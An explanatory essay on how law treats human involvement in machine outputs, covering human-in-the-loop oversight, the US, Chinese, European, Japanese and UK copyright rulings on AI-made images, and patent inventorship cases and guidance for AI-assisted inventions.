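# Human Involvement as a Test for Machine Outputs in Law and Decision-Making

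## What counts as human involvement, and what it would mean to overvalue it

Laws and institutions often treat a picture, a credit score or a hiring decision produced by software differently depending on whether a person took part in making it. A machine output is any text, image, invention, score, recommendation or decision that software produced wholly or partly. Human involvement is any part a person plays in producing, choosing, checking or approving a machine output. Both definitions are broad because most disputes are about which kinds of involvement should count, and for what.

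Three cases show the range of human involvement. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture that he said his software had made on its own. The office refused, and the courts upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law governs people who work alongside algorithms, describes a hypothetical company that leaves its hiring to software. The software scans a candidate's résumé and video answers for certain words and personality traits, then rejects her without anyone at the company looking at either. In the third case, also hypothetical, software at a benefits office gives every claim a risk score. Each morning a clerk opens the list of scores and clicks "approve" on all of them without reading a single file.

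### Four jobs for one test

In Thaler's case, human involvement is a condition for holding a right. US copyright law requires human authorship, meaning that a person, not a machine, originated the protected expression. Without a human author, nobody holds copyright in the picture, however good it is.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a job applicant can gain legal protections if the decision about them is solely automated, meaning that nobody else meaningfully took part in it. The hiring company therefore has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, if only to avoid those protections.

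Human oversight is the duty to have people monitor an AI system and be able to override or stop it, as a safeguard against error. Sometimes it helps. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse claimants of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, which is much better but still dreadful. This wasn't a controlled trial, so the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with.

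The clerk's click also puts the approval in the clerk's name, so the clerk can be blamed if the office stops a family's benefits by mistake. Credit works the same way when a prize committee asks who made a discovery. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper that classifies the ways such arrangements fail, warns against human "scapegoating", since the failures often lie outside the control of the person in the loop. The click exposes the clerk to blame without giving the claimant a real check on the decision. If a court accepted the click as meaningful human involvement, the claimant would also lose any protection against solely automated decisions.

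### Forms of involvement

A person can prompt software by describing what it should produce, select one result out of many, or edit a result by hand. Someone can also review the output against the facts, approve it so that it takes effect, or answer for it by signing it or paying when it goes wrong. These activities can easily occur separately. A clerk may approve an output without reviewing it, and a hospital director may answer for a diagnostic tool that she has never opened.

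Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, a philosophical paper on generative AI, argues against ranking the forms of involvement by effort, as if more work meant more authorship. Someone may write dozens of prompts, regenerate repeatedly and pick the final version, yet only have moved among the options the system laid out. Having had the original idea does not settle the matter either. For Cao, involvement counts when the person's own reasons shape how the work develops. She can form and revise those reasons as she goes, she reflects on them, they change the course of the work, and she could refuse the direction the system was taking. Cao adds that even this is not enough on its own to make her the author. The account is plausible as philosophy, but a registrar would struggle to use it because a finished picture shows little of the reasons behind it.

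The usual phrase for human involvement in decisions is "human in the loop", which Crootof and colleagues use for an individual who takes part with an algorithm in making one particular decision. Writers often contrast this person with a human *on* the loop, who supervises the process, and with systems where humans are *off* the loop and nobody takes part or watches, as with the hiring software.

The benefits clerk is in the loop under Crootof and colleagues' definition. They left competence out of it because lawmakers so often insert people without making sure that they can do the job. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) requires the person to exercise some meaningful influence over particular cases. That excludes the benefits clerk, who has the power to do so but doesn't use it. It also excludes the paper's own example of a motor vehicle clerk who tells a driver that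 his proof of insurance must be on paper and that she has no authority to make an exception. The paper quotes guidance from European data protection regulators, who likewise want more than "a token gesture" and expect a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Human involvement is therefore meaningful when someone with the authority, competence and information to change the result actually considers it.

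Even a reviewer with all of that can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Unlike the benefits clerk, who never opens the file, a reviewer with automation bias may skim it and side with the score anyway, and from the outside her work will look like a proper review.

A system can also look autonomous when people are directing it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe food-delivery robots on the Berkeley campus that seemed to steer themselves, while workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. In Crootof and colleagues' elevator example, every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing a floor, but no one is if the task is only moving the car up and down, now that elevator operators are gone. If the task is defined broadly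 enough, every system has people in the loop, since people designed it and picked its data. A test that every output passes can't distinguish between outputs, so lawmakers have to specify which decision and which person they mean.

### Three yardsticks

Overvaluation means giving human input more weight than a stated purpose justifies. A claim of overvaluation is meaningless unless the person making it names that purpose, and people who argue about it tend to have different purposes in mind.

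One way to compare human and AI work is to hide the source and measure how much people like a picture, or how often a decision turns out right. If people then rate the identical work lower when told that AI made it, the drop is a label effect, a change in judgement that cannot come from the work itself.

Blind ratings remove the label from a work but not the viewer's belief about who made it, because viewers guess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, was made by a human. The median respondent got 60% right. Respondents also named a favourite picture. Those who had judged the source of their favourite called it human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for both AI-made and human-made favourites.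 Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people like a picture because they think a human made it or think a human made it because they like it, and both may be true.

A rule requiring human involvement can also be judged by the purpose lawmakers gave for it, which may not be accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, and only some concern getting the answer right. Others include giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, having someone to hold liable, slowing the process down, and preserving jobs. A reviewer who corrects nothing may still serve several of these purposes. But Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which role they want the person to play, and when a rule has no stated purpose, critics have nothing to measure it against.

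The remaining yardstick is the value of human participation for its own sake. Someone may care that a person wrote the eulogy, however well it reads. This can rest on human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ in kind from all other agents and rank above them in moral value, but it doesn't have to. Someone can want a friend's own words without ranking species. Participation can also matter to the person who participates. In the three experiments of *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), with 651 people in all, makers found their AI-assisted work less authentic than work they had done without AI, and felt less connected to it. Their sense of having put less love into it statistically accounted for the authenticity gap, over and above perceived effort and quality. These are self-reports from makers, not buyers, but they point to something that a blind comparison of finished works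 would miss.

### One picture, two prices

Suppose a gallery sells identical prints of one picture. Buyers pay 100 when the picture is labeled as made by a human and 70 when it is labeled as made by AI. Quality cannot explain any of the difference of 30, so by the hidden-source yardstick all of it is overvaluation.

The two prices do not show whether buyers pay more for the human label or less for the AI label. To find out, the gallery needs a price for prints with no label. If unlabelled prints sell for 70, buyers add 30 for a human and take nothing off for AI; if they sell for 100, buyers are penalising AI. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a co-author found that people who knew the source favoured content by humans but showed no aversion to content from AI, which resembles the first case. The no-label price is a slightly unreliable baseline, though, because Chen and colleagues'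 data suggest that buyers who love a picture may assume a person made it.

Whether the extra 30 is worth paying depends on the buyer's stated purpose. A public fund that exists to support working artists has good reason to pay it. A hospital that wants calming pictures for its corridors doesn't, unless reading the label makes patients calmer.

By the participation yardstick, the 30 may not be a mistake. Buyers may simply want a picture that a person made, as they might want a letter from a person, and value that at 30. But this defence covers only the part of the 30 that pays for participation, and buyers may also be paying for other things, such as status or the hope of resale. The economist Thorstein Veblen made the point about status in 1899 by comparing a handmade silver spoon with a machine-made one of base metal. The Driehaus Museum's *Thorstein Veblen and the ‘Theory of the Leisure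 Class’* recounts that the two serve soup equally well, yet the handmade one gratifies the sense of beauty. Veblen suspected that much of what people found beautiful in it was its expense.

The defence also fails if the human participation is missing. Buyers who pay 100 for the work of someone who typed one prompt have overpaid by their own standard. People seem to be poor judges of how much a human contributed. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), evaluators rated work with an AI label lower even when the AI had only assisted a human artist, and they gave the artist more credit after first considering art made by AI alone. The artist's contribution was the same in both comparisons.

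Real markets partly resemble the example. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human-made ones. Telling listeners that the songs were AI-generated lowered both their wish to hear them again and the price they would pay. Most of that effect came from pop listeners. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings.

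How much people appear to value human work depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But when Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the start of a short story with real incentives, the AI label lowered their ratings without changing how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish it. That held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. So a preference stated in a questionnaire could disappear when people have to spend their own money. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a stricter test using a series of auctions of artworks and poetry mugs. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

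### The uniqueness hypothesis

One explanation for overvaluation is that decision-makers want to protect a human uniqueness belief, the belief that some capacity, such as creativity or judgement, belongs only to humans. The explanation depends on three links and fails if any one of them fails. Decision-makers could still overvalue human involvement for other reasons, such as habit or lobbying by professions that want to keep their work.

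The threat link is the claim that people feel machines threaten human uniqueness. Surveys can measure belief in that uniqueness, and *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) reports that people who held the belief more strongly were less willing to use generative AI, although emotional reactions to contact with the AI mattered more. A survey like this cannot establish whether the belief or the reluctance came first. Believing in human uniqueness is also different from feeling threatened, since a person can be convinced that machines will never write real poetry and feel no threat from them. Testing for threat takes an experiment that raises it in some participants and not in others, for instance by showing only some of them what AI can do.

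The valuation link is the claim that this feeling of threat changes how people value outputs. Experiments that change only the label can show whether people value the same output less when they believe a machine made it. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four such experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made. The link also requires evidence that threat is the cause. Chen and colleagues note in their review that the penalty was larger among people who regard creativity as uniquely human, which helps the case for threat. But viewers may also be rewarding effort or a connection with the maker, and an experiment has to separate those motives from threat to support the hypothesis.

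The power link requires judges, registrars, patent examiners and legislators to act on the changed valuation. Rulings are weak evidence of this because they contain only the reasons judges chose to give. A judge who reads "author" in a statute to mean a person would refuse copyright in Thaler's picture whether or not machines trouble her. Better evidence would come from giving legal professionals the same file labeled as human or machine work, or from surveys that compare their feelings about AI with their decisions. Audits of human reviewers help answer a separate question, whether the reviewers improve results enough to justify the weight the rules give them. If they do, a rule that requires them for accuracy does not overvalue them, whatever its drafters felt about machines.

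## Copyright rulings on works made with AI

In the United States, the author of an original work owns the copyright as soon as they fix the work in some lasting form, such as a canvas or a computer file. Registration with the US Copyright Office is optional, but an American author generally needs it before suing someone for copying the work. Both of the American lawsuits below began with an application to register a work.

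An examiner at the Copyright Office first checks that a human made the work. She then separates that person's expression from the underlying ideas, because copyright covers the way someone painted a harbour at sunset and not the idea of painting one. The expression must also be original, which means the person didn't copy it and used at least a very small amount of creativity. Finally, if more than a trivial amount of the work was made by someone else or has no human author, the applicant must exclude that material from the claim. When a work involves AI, the hard part is deciding whose expression it is.

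### Thaler and the word "author"

Stephen Thaler made that part unusually easy. On the form he filed in 2019 for a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, he named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and he wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. He kept to this account through two requests for reconsideration. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), three federal appeal judges in Washington upheld the refusal. (Shira Perlmutter, the other party, heads the Copyright Office.)

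Congress never defined "author" in the Copyright Act, so the judges worked out the meaning from the rest of the statute. An author owns the copyright from the moment the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Authors have nationalities and homes, and owners sign documents to transfer their rights. People who create a joint work must intend to merge their contributions, but machines, the judges wrote, "lack minds and do not intend anything". Wherever Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as tools.

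The judges admitted that no single provision on this list settles the matter. Plenty of authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married American women wrote copyrightable books while the law barred them from owning the copyright. But the judges argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. They also noted that the head of the Copyright Office raised the question of computer authorship in a report to Congress in 1966, and that the Office wrote human authorship into its rules in 1973. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 later described the computer as an inert instrument, like a camera or a typewriter. The court inferred that Congress had a human in mind when it used the word "author" again in the 1976 Act. The commission's description fits an image generator badly, but the court used this history only to establish what the word meant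 in 1976, and it is good evidence of that.

Thaler's best textual argument was that companies can already be authors, since the Copyright Act treats an employer as the author of a manual its employee writes. The judges answered that the Act says only that the employer is "considered" the author, so a human still has to create the work before the employer can take over the rights. Thaler also argued that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative software. The court replied that people who use AI can still claim their own contributions, that the Creativity Machine doesn't respond to incentives, and that Congress should settle any remaining policy question. The judges conceded that future machines might be different, giving the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, but said Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with those when they arrive.

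The court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. It did not consider whether Thaler was the author because he had built and run the software, since he had not raised that argument before the Copyright Office. It also declined to say how much control a person must have over a work to count as its author. The ruling therefore covers only works whose applicants say that no human authored them, and few applicants will say that.

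The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, a group of professors who wanted Thaler to win had asked the justices to take the case, as had two conservative organisations that wanted a definitive ruling that AI-created works get no copyright. The government's lawyer urged the Court not to take it. A refusal to hear an appeal doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, so the D.C. Circuit's reading binds only the federal courts in Washington, though no American court has ruled the other way.

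### The Copyright Office's test

The judges left open the question that most users of AI care about. The U.S. Copyright Office answered it in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). Using AI as an assistant does not affect copyright. A film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger, or a novelist who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book herself, keeps the same rights as before. The test applies when the system makes expressive choices, and it treats three kinds of human contribution differently.

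The U.S. Copyright Office considers prompts alone insufficient for copyright, because a prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how that idea is expressed. Its staff asked Google's Gemini for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with instructions about light and style. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt had requested. The system also supplied details the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. When staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

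In the US Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't earn the user copyright in the output, because each attempt only produces another chance result. The effort doesn't count either. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright rewards originality and not hard work. The Office also agreed with commenters who argued that choosing one output from the results is not a creative act.

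The first cat is better evidence than the second because it includes details that nobody had asked for. The second is weaker evidence than it looks. Midjourney, a popular image generator, returns nearly identical pictures for the same prompt if the user fixes the "seed", the number that starts the random part of the process. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but gives the user no more control over it. The Office accepts this distinction, writing that the degree of human control matters, not predictability.

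Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Copyright Office that someone who instructs the system in enough detail for the output to reflect her own conception should be the output's author. The Office disagreed, partly over the factual question of how closely outputs follow instructions. It limited its conclusion to the technology generally available at the time and said that better control might call for a different one. Newer image models give users more control by accepting corrections in plain English, so a user can keep a picture and change one part of it. The rule on prompts is therefore the part of the test most likely to become outdated.

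People can also give an AI system their own work as a starting point. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave one a hand-drawn mask with flowers and asked for a photorealistic cyborg. The outline of the mask, the stems and the four leaves were still recognisable in the result, *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered it, but only for the human drawing that a viewer can still perceive. Yet it refused to register *Suryast*, which the applicant made by having software repaint his own photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The review board found too little human authorship. It is hard to predict from these two outcomes how much of an original must survive for a work to be registered.

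The Office also protects the creative selection and arrangement of AI material, and creative changes to it. It first registered the whole of Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, then learned that Midjourney had generated the pictures from what Kashtanova described as hundreds or thousands of prompts. It cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the pictures and arranged them with the words, but not the pictures themselves. Others may therefore copy a single picture from the comic, but may not reprint its pages. Edits to individual pictures could still be protected if they were creative enough.

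By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material on similar terms, and a year later it put the number in the thousands. Artists who use AI usually get copyright in only part of the work.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen sought copyright in the whole of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney that won a state art competition. His September 2022 application named him as sole author and didn't mention AI. The Copyright Office learned of Midjourney's role from press coverage and asked for his prompts. He declined, saying that sharing them would be like explaining a magic trick, and offered a general description instead.

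The U.S. Copyright Office's brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how Allen made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four pictures and he asked for variations on one, until he got one he found acceptable. He then enlarged it and removed flaws in Photoshop. The examiner thought this later work added "new creative authorship" and was willing to consider registering the picture if Allen excluded the underlying Midjourney image. He refused, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024.

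IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises Allen's motion for judgment, which relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*. In that 1884 case, the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait even though a camera had produced it. Allen says that he too had a picture in mind and used a machine to realise it, choosing the genre, tone, colours and period over more than 600 prompts. He adds that *Feist* requires only a spark of creativity, and that a prize-winning picture surely has one. He also argues that unforeseen results have always been part of making art, and that by refusing registration the Office is trying to "police a creator's methods".

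The Copyright Office agrees that using a machine doesn't rule out copyright. It says Sarony won because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen doesn't claim to have specified the number of people in his scene, the colour of particular dresses or where the light falls. The Office objects that most of the creativity in the picture wasn't Allen's. It never said that the picture lacked a spark of creativity.

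The brief uses cases in which one person instructed another to show where authorship stops. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. A man who had a printer combine his maps could be an author, because his instructions were so detailed that the printer only had to carry them out. The Office compares Allen to the woman. It cites Midjourney's user guide, which warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which returned twelve quite different pitchers. It also says that nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. At every step, he could only accept or reject the whole picture.

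Most of this evidence concerns short prompts. The owl pitcher prompt is three words long, while Allen says he wrote something far more elaborate. He kept his prompts out of the case, although they would be the best evidence in it if they did determine much of the picture.

Allen's fallback argument is that an artist can adopt an accident. In 1951 a federal appeals court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could keep the variation and copyright it. The Copyright Office replies that the slip came from the engraver's own hand, and that approving something doesn't make it one's own expression. Allen concedes in his motion that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. His claim to the entire image seems to me weakest on this point.

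The judge has to interpret the Copyright Act independently, but the Office argues that its application of the Act to Allen's picture should be overturned only if it was unreasonable. The court could therefore rule against Allen because he neither disclosed his prompts nor excluded anything from his claim, and say little about other people's prompts. If Allen wins, the Office argues, he gets a new examination rather than a certificate. In a footnote to its brief, the Office states that the case doesn't concern the newer models that allow step-by-step editing. The law firm McBrayer had expected a decision by the end of September 2026, but *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) still described the lawsuit as pending on 25 November, with both sides asking for judgment.

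### The same question abroad

Thaler told the Supreme Court that China and the United Kingdom were friendlier to AI works, which is partly true of China. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Liu had used it to illustrate an online article without permission. The court held that software cannot be an author but that Li was one, because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters and adjusted them after seeing early results. In its view, the picture reflected his personal judgement. The US Copyright Office compares much the same steps to rolling dice. The court awarded Li 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

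A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, later rejected a copyright claim by a designer named Feng, who had used Midjourney to make pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. Feng could not produce records of the creative process or generate the pictures again, and so could not prove any original contribution. The ruling does not contradict *Li v. Liu* in principle, but it gives Chinese artists who use AI image generators a reason to keep records of their prompts.

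In the European Union, copyright protects a work only if it reflects its author's free and creative choices. Applying that standard in 2026, a Munich court refused to protect logos that a claimant had made by prompting, because his instructions had left the actual design to the software. In 2025 Italy added a similar requirement to its copyright statute, which now covers works of *human* creativity, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. Italian courts will have to decide whether prompting counts as such work.

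Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance in 2024 that falls between the American and Chinese positions. Officials consider how detailed the user's instructions are and give no credit for a large number of attempts alone. But someone who studies each result and then revises the instructions may have a claim to copyright.

The United Kingdom has taken a different route since 1988. When a computer generates a work that has no human author, its copyright statute treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as the author. Protection lasts 50 years. On its face, this covers the kind of work that Thaler described on his American copyright application. It is less clear who made the arrangements when millions of people use one company's model. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, an English judge credited the programmer, not the player, with the images on the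 screen. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether to keep the provision.

### One harbour under seven rules

Suppose an illustrator writes 600 prompts for a picture of a harbour at night, revising the prompt after each result, and accepts one image. She crops an empty strip off the left side and repaints three fishing boats by hand. She keeps no record of the prompts.

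If she painted the boats with any creativity, she owns the copyright in them in all of these places. In the United States, she would have to exclude the rest of the picture from her registration. The crop probably adds no protection because it is a single small choice, although nobody has litigated one like it. A rival could paint out her boats and sell the harbour image. The table gives the likeliest answer for the harbour, based on each court's or legislature's reasoning.

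| Where | Who owns the harbour? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody | Prompts don't count, however many she writes |
| Beijing, following *Li v. Liu* | Probably the illustrator | Whether her prompts and adjustments reflect her own judgement |
| Zhangjiagang, following the Feng ruling | Probably nobody | She has no record to prove her input |
| Munich | Probably nobody | Whether her prompts settled the design or left it to the software |
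| Italy | Unclear | Whether prompting is "intellectual work" |
| Japan | Possibly the illustrator | How detailed her instructions were, and how she revised them |
| United Kingdom | The illustrator or the software company | Who made the necessary arrangements |

A user who kept a log of her work might win in Zhangjiagang and would have a stronger case in Japan, but the log would make no difference in the United States. American examiners ask whether the prompts controlled the picture, while the Beijing judges asked whether the person made real choices in creating it. A user can make hundreds of real choices and still have very little control over the picture. Whether choice or control deserves a property right depends on why authors should have rights.

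### Do photographers get an easier test?

Allen argues that if the Office applied its policy consistently, it would have to invalidate many existing registrations. Many commenters on AI and copyright have made the same objection. Jackson Pollock didn't decide where each drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer may leave a camera by a stream and wait for an animal to trip it. Both can hold copyright, so these critics ask why the user of an image generator must show control over details.

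The U.S. Copyright Office answers that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. A wildlife photographer chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure. Chance enters the work, but within limits the artist set. In its brief the Office adds that photographers' rights are narrower than people suppose, citing *Harney v. Sony*, which concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them, because he had created none of these.

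This reasoning deals with chance well enough, but it deals less well with the ordinary snapshot. Someone who takes a photo on a phone leaves focus, exposure and colour to software, and contributes little beyond choosing where to stand and when to tap. American law would normally give her a copyright, though a thin one covering mostly the framing. But Allen's 624 prompts give him no copyright in the picture, even where a colour scheme or composition he asked for appeared in it.

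The Office explains that the framing of a photograph is expression, while "muted colours" or "Renaissance style" is an idea. This distinction is much older than AI, and it also defeats authorship claims by people who commission human artists. I think it justifies refusing Allen copyright in the whole image. It is less convincing for a very long prompt that specifies where things stand and how the light falls, because at some point a description becomes as specific as a camera angle. The Office accepts this in theory but says no prompt has yet been that specific. Neither side has proposed a measure of control that would work for both phone photographs and prompts, so for now the charge of a double standard is plausible in borderline cases but unproved.

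The commission analogy shows at most that Allen didn't make the image. When a collector tells a painter what to paint, the painter is the author, not the collector, but when Allen tells Midjourney what to paint, nobody is. To conclude that the image belongs to no one, the Office also needs *Thaler* and older rulings on things no human made, including a monkey's photographs and a Chicago wildflower garden whose form the judges credited to nature.

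The older cases also help show whether the rule comes from a wish to keep humans special. The Office wrote down the requirement in 1973, and courts have since applied it to a monkey and a garden, so anxiety about image generators can't explain why it exists. That anxiety could still explain how strictly officials apply it now. When the Office published its test, Perlmutter said that its conclusions "turn on the centrality of human creativity to copyright" (quoted in U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Her statement is consistent with both a plain reading of the statute and a feeling that machines are encroaching on human territory.

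Judges choose which reasons to give in a ruling, but readers can check whether those reasons hold up. Most of the reasons in *Thaler* concern property, inheritance and lifespan, and would hold even if everyone agreed that machines were creative. The judges' aside about Data, the *Star Trek* android, also counts a little against the idea that they regard authorship as human by nature. Officials began questioning Allen's application only after the press had reported his use of AI, but this doesn't reveal a motive, since an unbiased examiner applying the rule would have done the same.

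## Rules on credit for inventions and discoveries made with AI

Unlike copyright, a patent covers a working idea itself, such as a new drug or a new kind of lock, if it is useful and would not have been obvious to people skilled in the field. The owner can stop others from making or selling the invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Naming the wrong inventor can cost the owner the patent.

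One reason patent law requires a human inventor is the way ownership works. In the United States, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, and a company usually owns its engineers' inventions because they signed them over. Each inventor also signs an oath that she believes she is the original inventor, and deliberately lying in it is a crime. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) gives another reason, that patents exist to encourage and reward human ingenuity. This reason is weaker, because a drug company deciding whether to pay for an AI system also responds to incentives, even if none of its employees came up with the invention.

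### Conception

American courts treat whoever conceived an invention as its inventor. Conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, a definition repeated in the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The inventor must have a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or a research plan. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Lawyers call carrying it out "reduction to practice", and a technician who does only that is not an inventor.

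A 1994 case over the HIV drug AZT shows how separate the two steps can be. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome decided to use AZT against HIV and drafted a patent application. Government researchers then showed that the drug worked against the virus in human cells. The court held that, for most of the patents in dispute, the company's scientists had conceived the treatment before they knew it would work, and the government researchers had only confirmed their idea.

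### DABUS in three courts

Stephen Thaler, who lost the American case over his software's picture, has also tested the rule on inventors. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes two of the inventions he tried to patent: a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention, and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor and said neither he nor anyone else met the usual criteria for inventorship.

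Thaler lost in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases. Congress defined an inventor as an "individual", which the Supreme Court ordinarily takes to mean a human being, whereas a "person" can be a company (Foley & Lardner, 2022). The judges also noted that Congress used "himself or herself" for inventors and never "itself". They found the text clear enough that they did not have to consider whether a machine can invent. They did not decide whether people can patent inventions they made with AI's help (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

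The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023, also relying on the wording of the statute. He had argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges replied that this principle applies to physical things, not to inventions. But they added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

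Thaler offered Germany's Federal Court of Justice several versions of the form. In June 2024 the court accepted the one that named him as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The judges agreed that only a human can be an inventor. But they held that a person whose contribution significantly influenced the result can be the inventor even if an AI system found the solution. They also held that no known system finds inventions without any human preparation or influence. The German patent office doesn't check whether the person named on the form is the actual inventor.

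Thaler could therefore apply for a German patent on the container for which his American application had failed. He had done no more work on it and had changed only what he wrote on the form. The German approach is practical, but it makes naming a human inventor almost a formality, since a person set nearly every AI system running.

### One chemist under two sets of guidance

The Federal Circuit left the USPTO to decide how to treat inventions to which both a person and an AI system contributed, and the office has given two answers in under two years.

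In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about which members of a human team count as joint inventors. Each must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice. The contribution must also be significant relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what the field already knows. The USPTO applied this test to a person working with AI, although the AI itself could not be named as an inventor. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2024), the person also had to recognise and appreciate the invention. Every claim in the patent, meaning each numbered statement of what it covers, needed a human inventor.

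The USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions on 28 November 2025. The office reasoned that the *Pannu* test determines credit among several people, so the test does not apply when one person works with software. It now treats AI systems, like laboratory equipment and research databases, as tools that may "generate ideas" but never share the credit. An examiner asks only whether the person conceived the invention. If several people contributed, the *Pannu* test still applies among them.

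Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme, and the model proposes ten. She makes and tests all ten, and nine fail. She applies for a patent on the one that works, without changing it.

Under the 2024 guidance, her claim was doubtful. Her request only stated a goal, which is not conception. Her tests reduced the molecule to practice, but as the law firm Fish & Richardson points out, that is not enough when somebody else conceived the invention. The USPTO did accept that a successful experiment on a model's output, or a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution, could sometimes count as a significant contribution. Her claim would have been much stronger if she had altered the tenth molecule herself.

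Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's 2025 guidance, a chemist who tests ten compounds suggested by an AI model can probably patent one that works. Courts expect the inventor of a chemical to know its structure and a way to make it, and she knows both by the end of her tests. Nobody compares her contribution with the model's. Examiners also presume that the people named on the application are the real inventors, so they have little reason to ask where the ten compounds came from.

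A competitor could still challenge the chemist in court, because neither version of the guidance binds judges. Conception means forming an idea in the mind, and she got this one from a model's output. If a colleague had proposed the ten molecules, the colleague would be the inventor and the chemist would be in much the same position as the government researchers in the AZT case. When a model proposes them, she gets all the credit for doing the same work.

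The USPTO's section on plants partly supports the competitor. Under the plant patent statute, someone who finds an unusual plant, recognizes its distinctive qualities and propagates it cannot patent it unless she also helped to create it. The office applies this rule to plants bred with AI too. A court need not extend the rule to molecules, because it comes from the plant statute, but the chemist's position is uncomfortably similar to the plant finder's.

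The 2025 approach gives her too much credit if patents are meant to reward whoever had the idea. But if they are meant to get useful molecules tested and published, she deserves some credit, because without her nobody would know which of the ten works. Either way, anxiety about machines doesn't explain the 2025 approach well, because that approach makes it easier for people who use machines to get patents.

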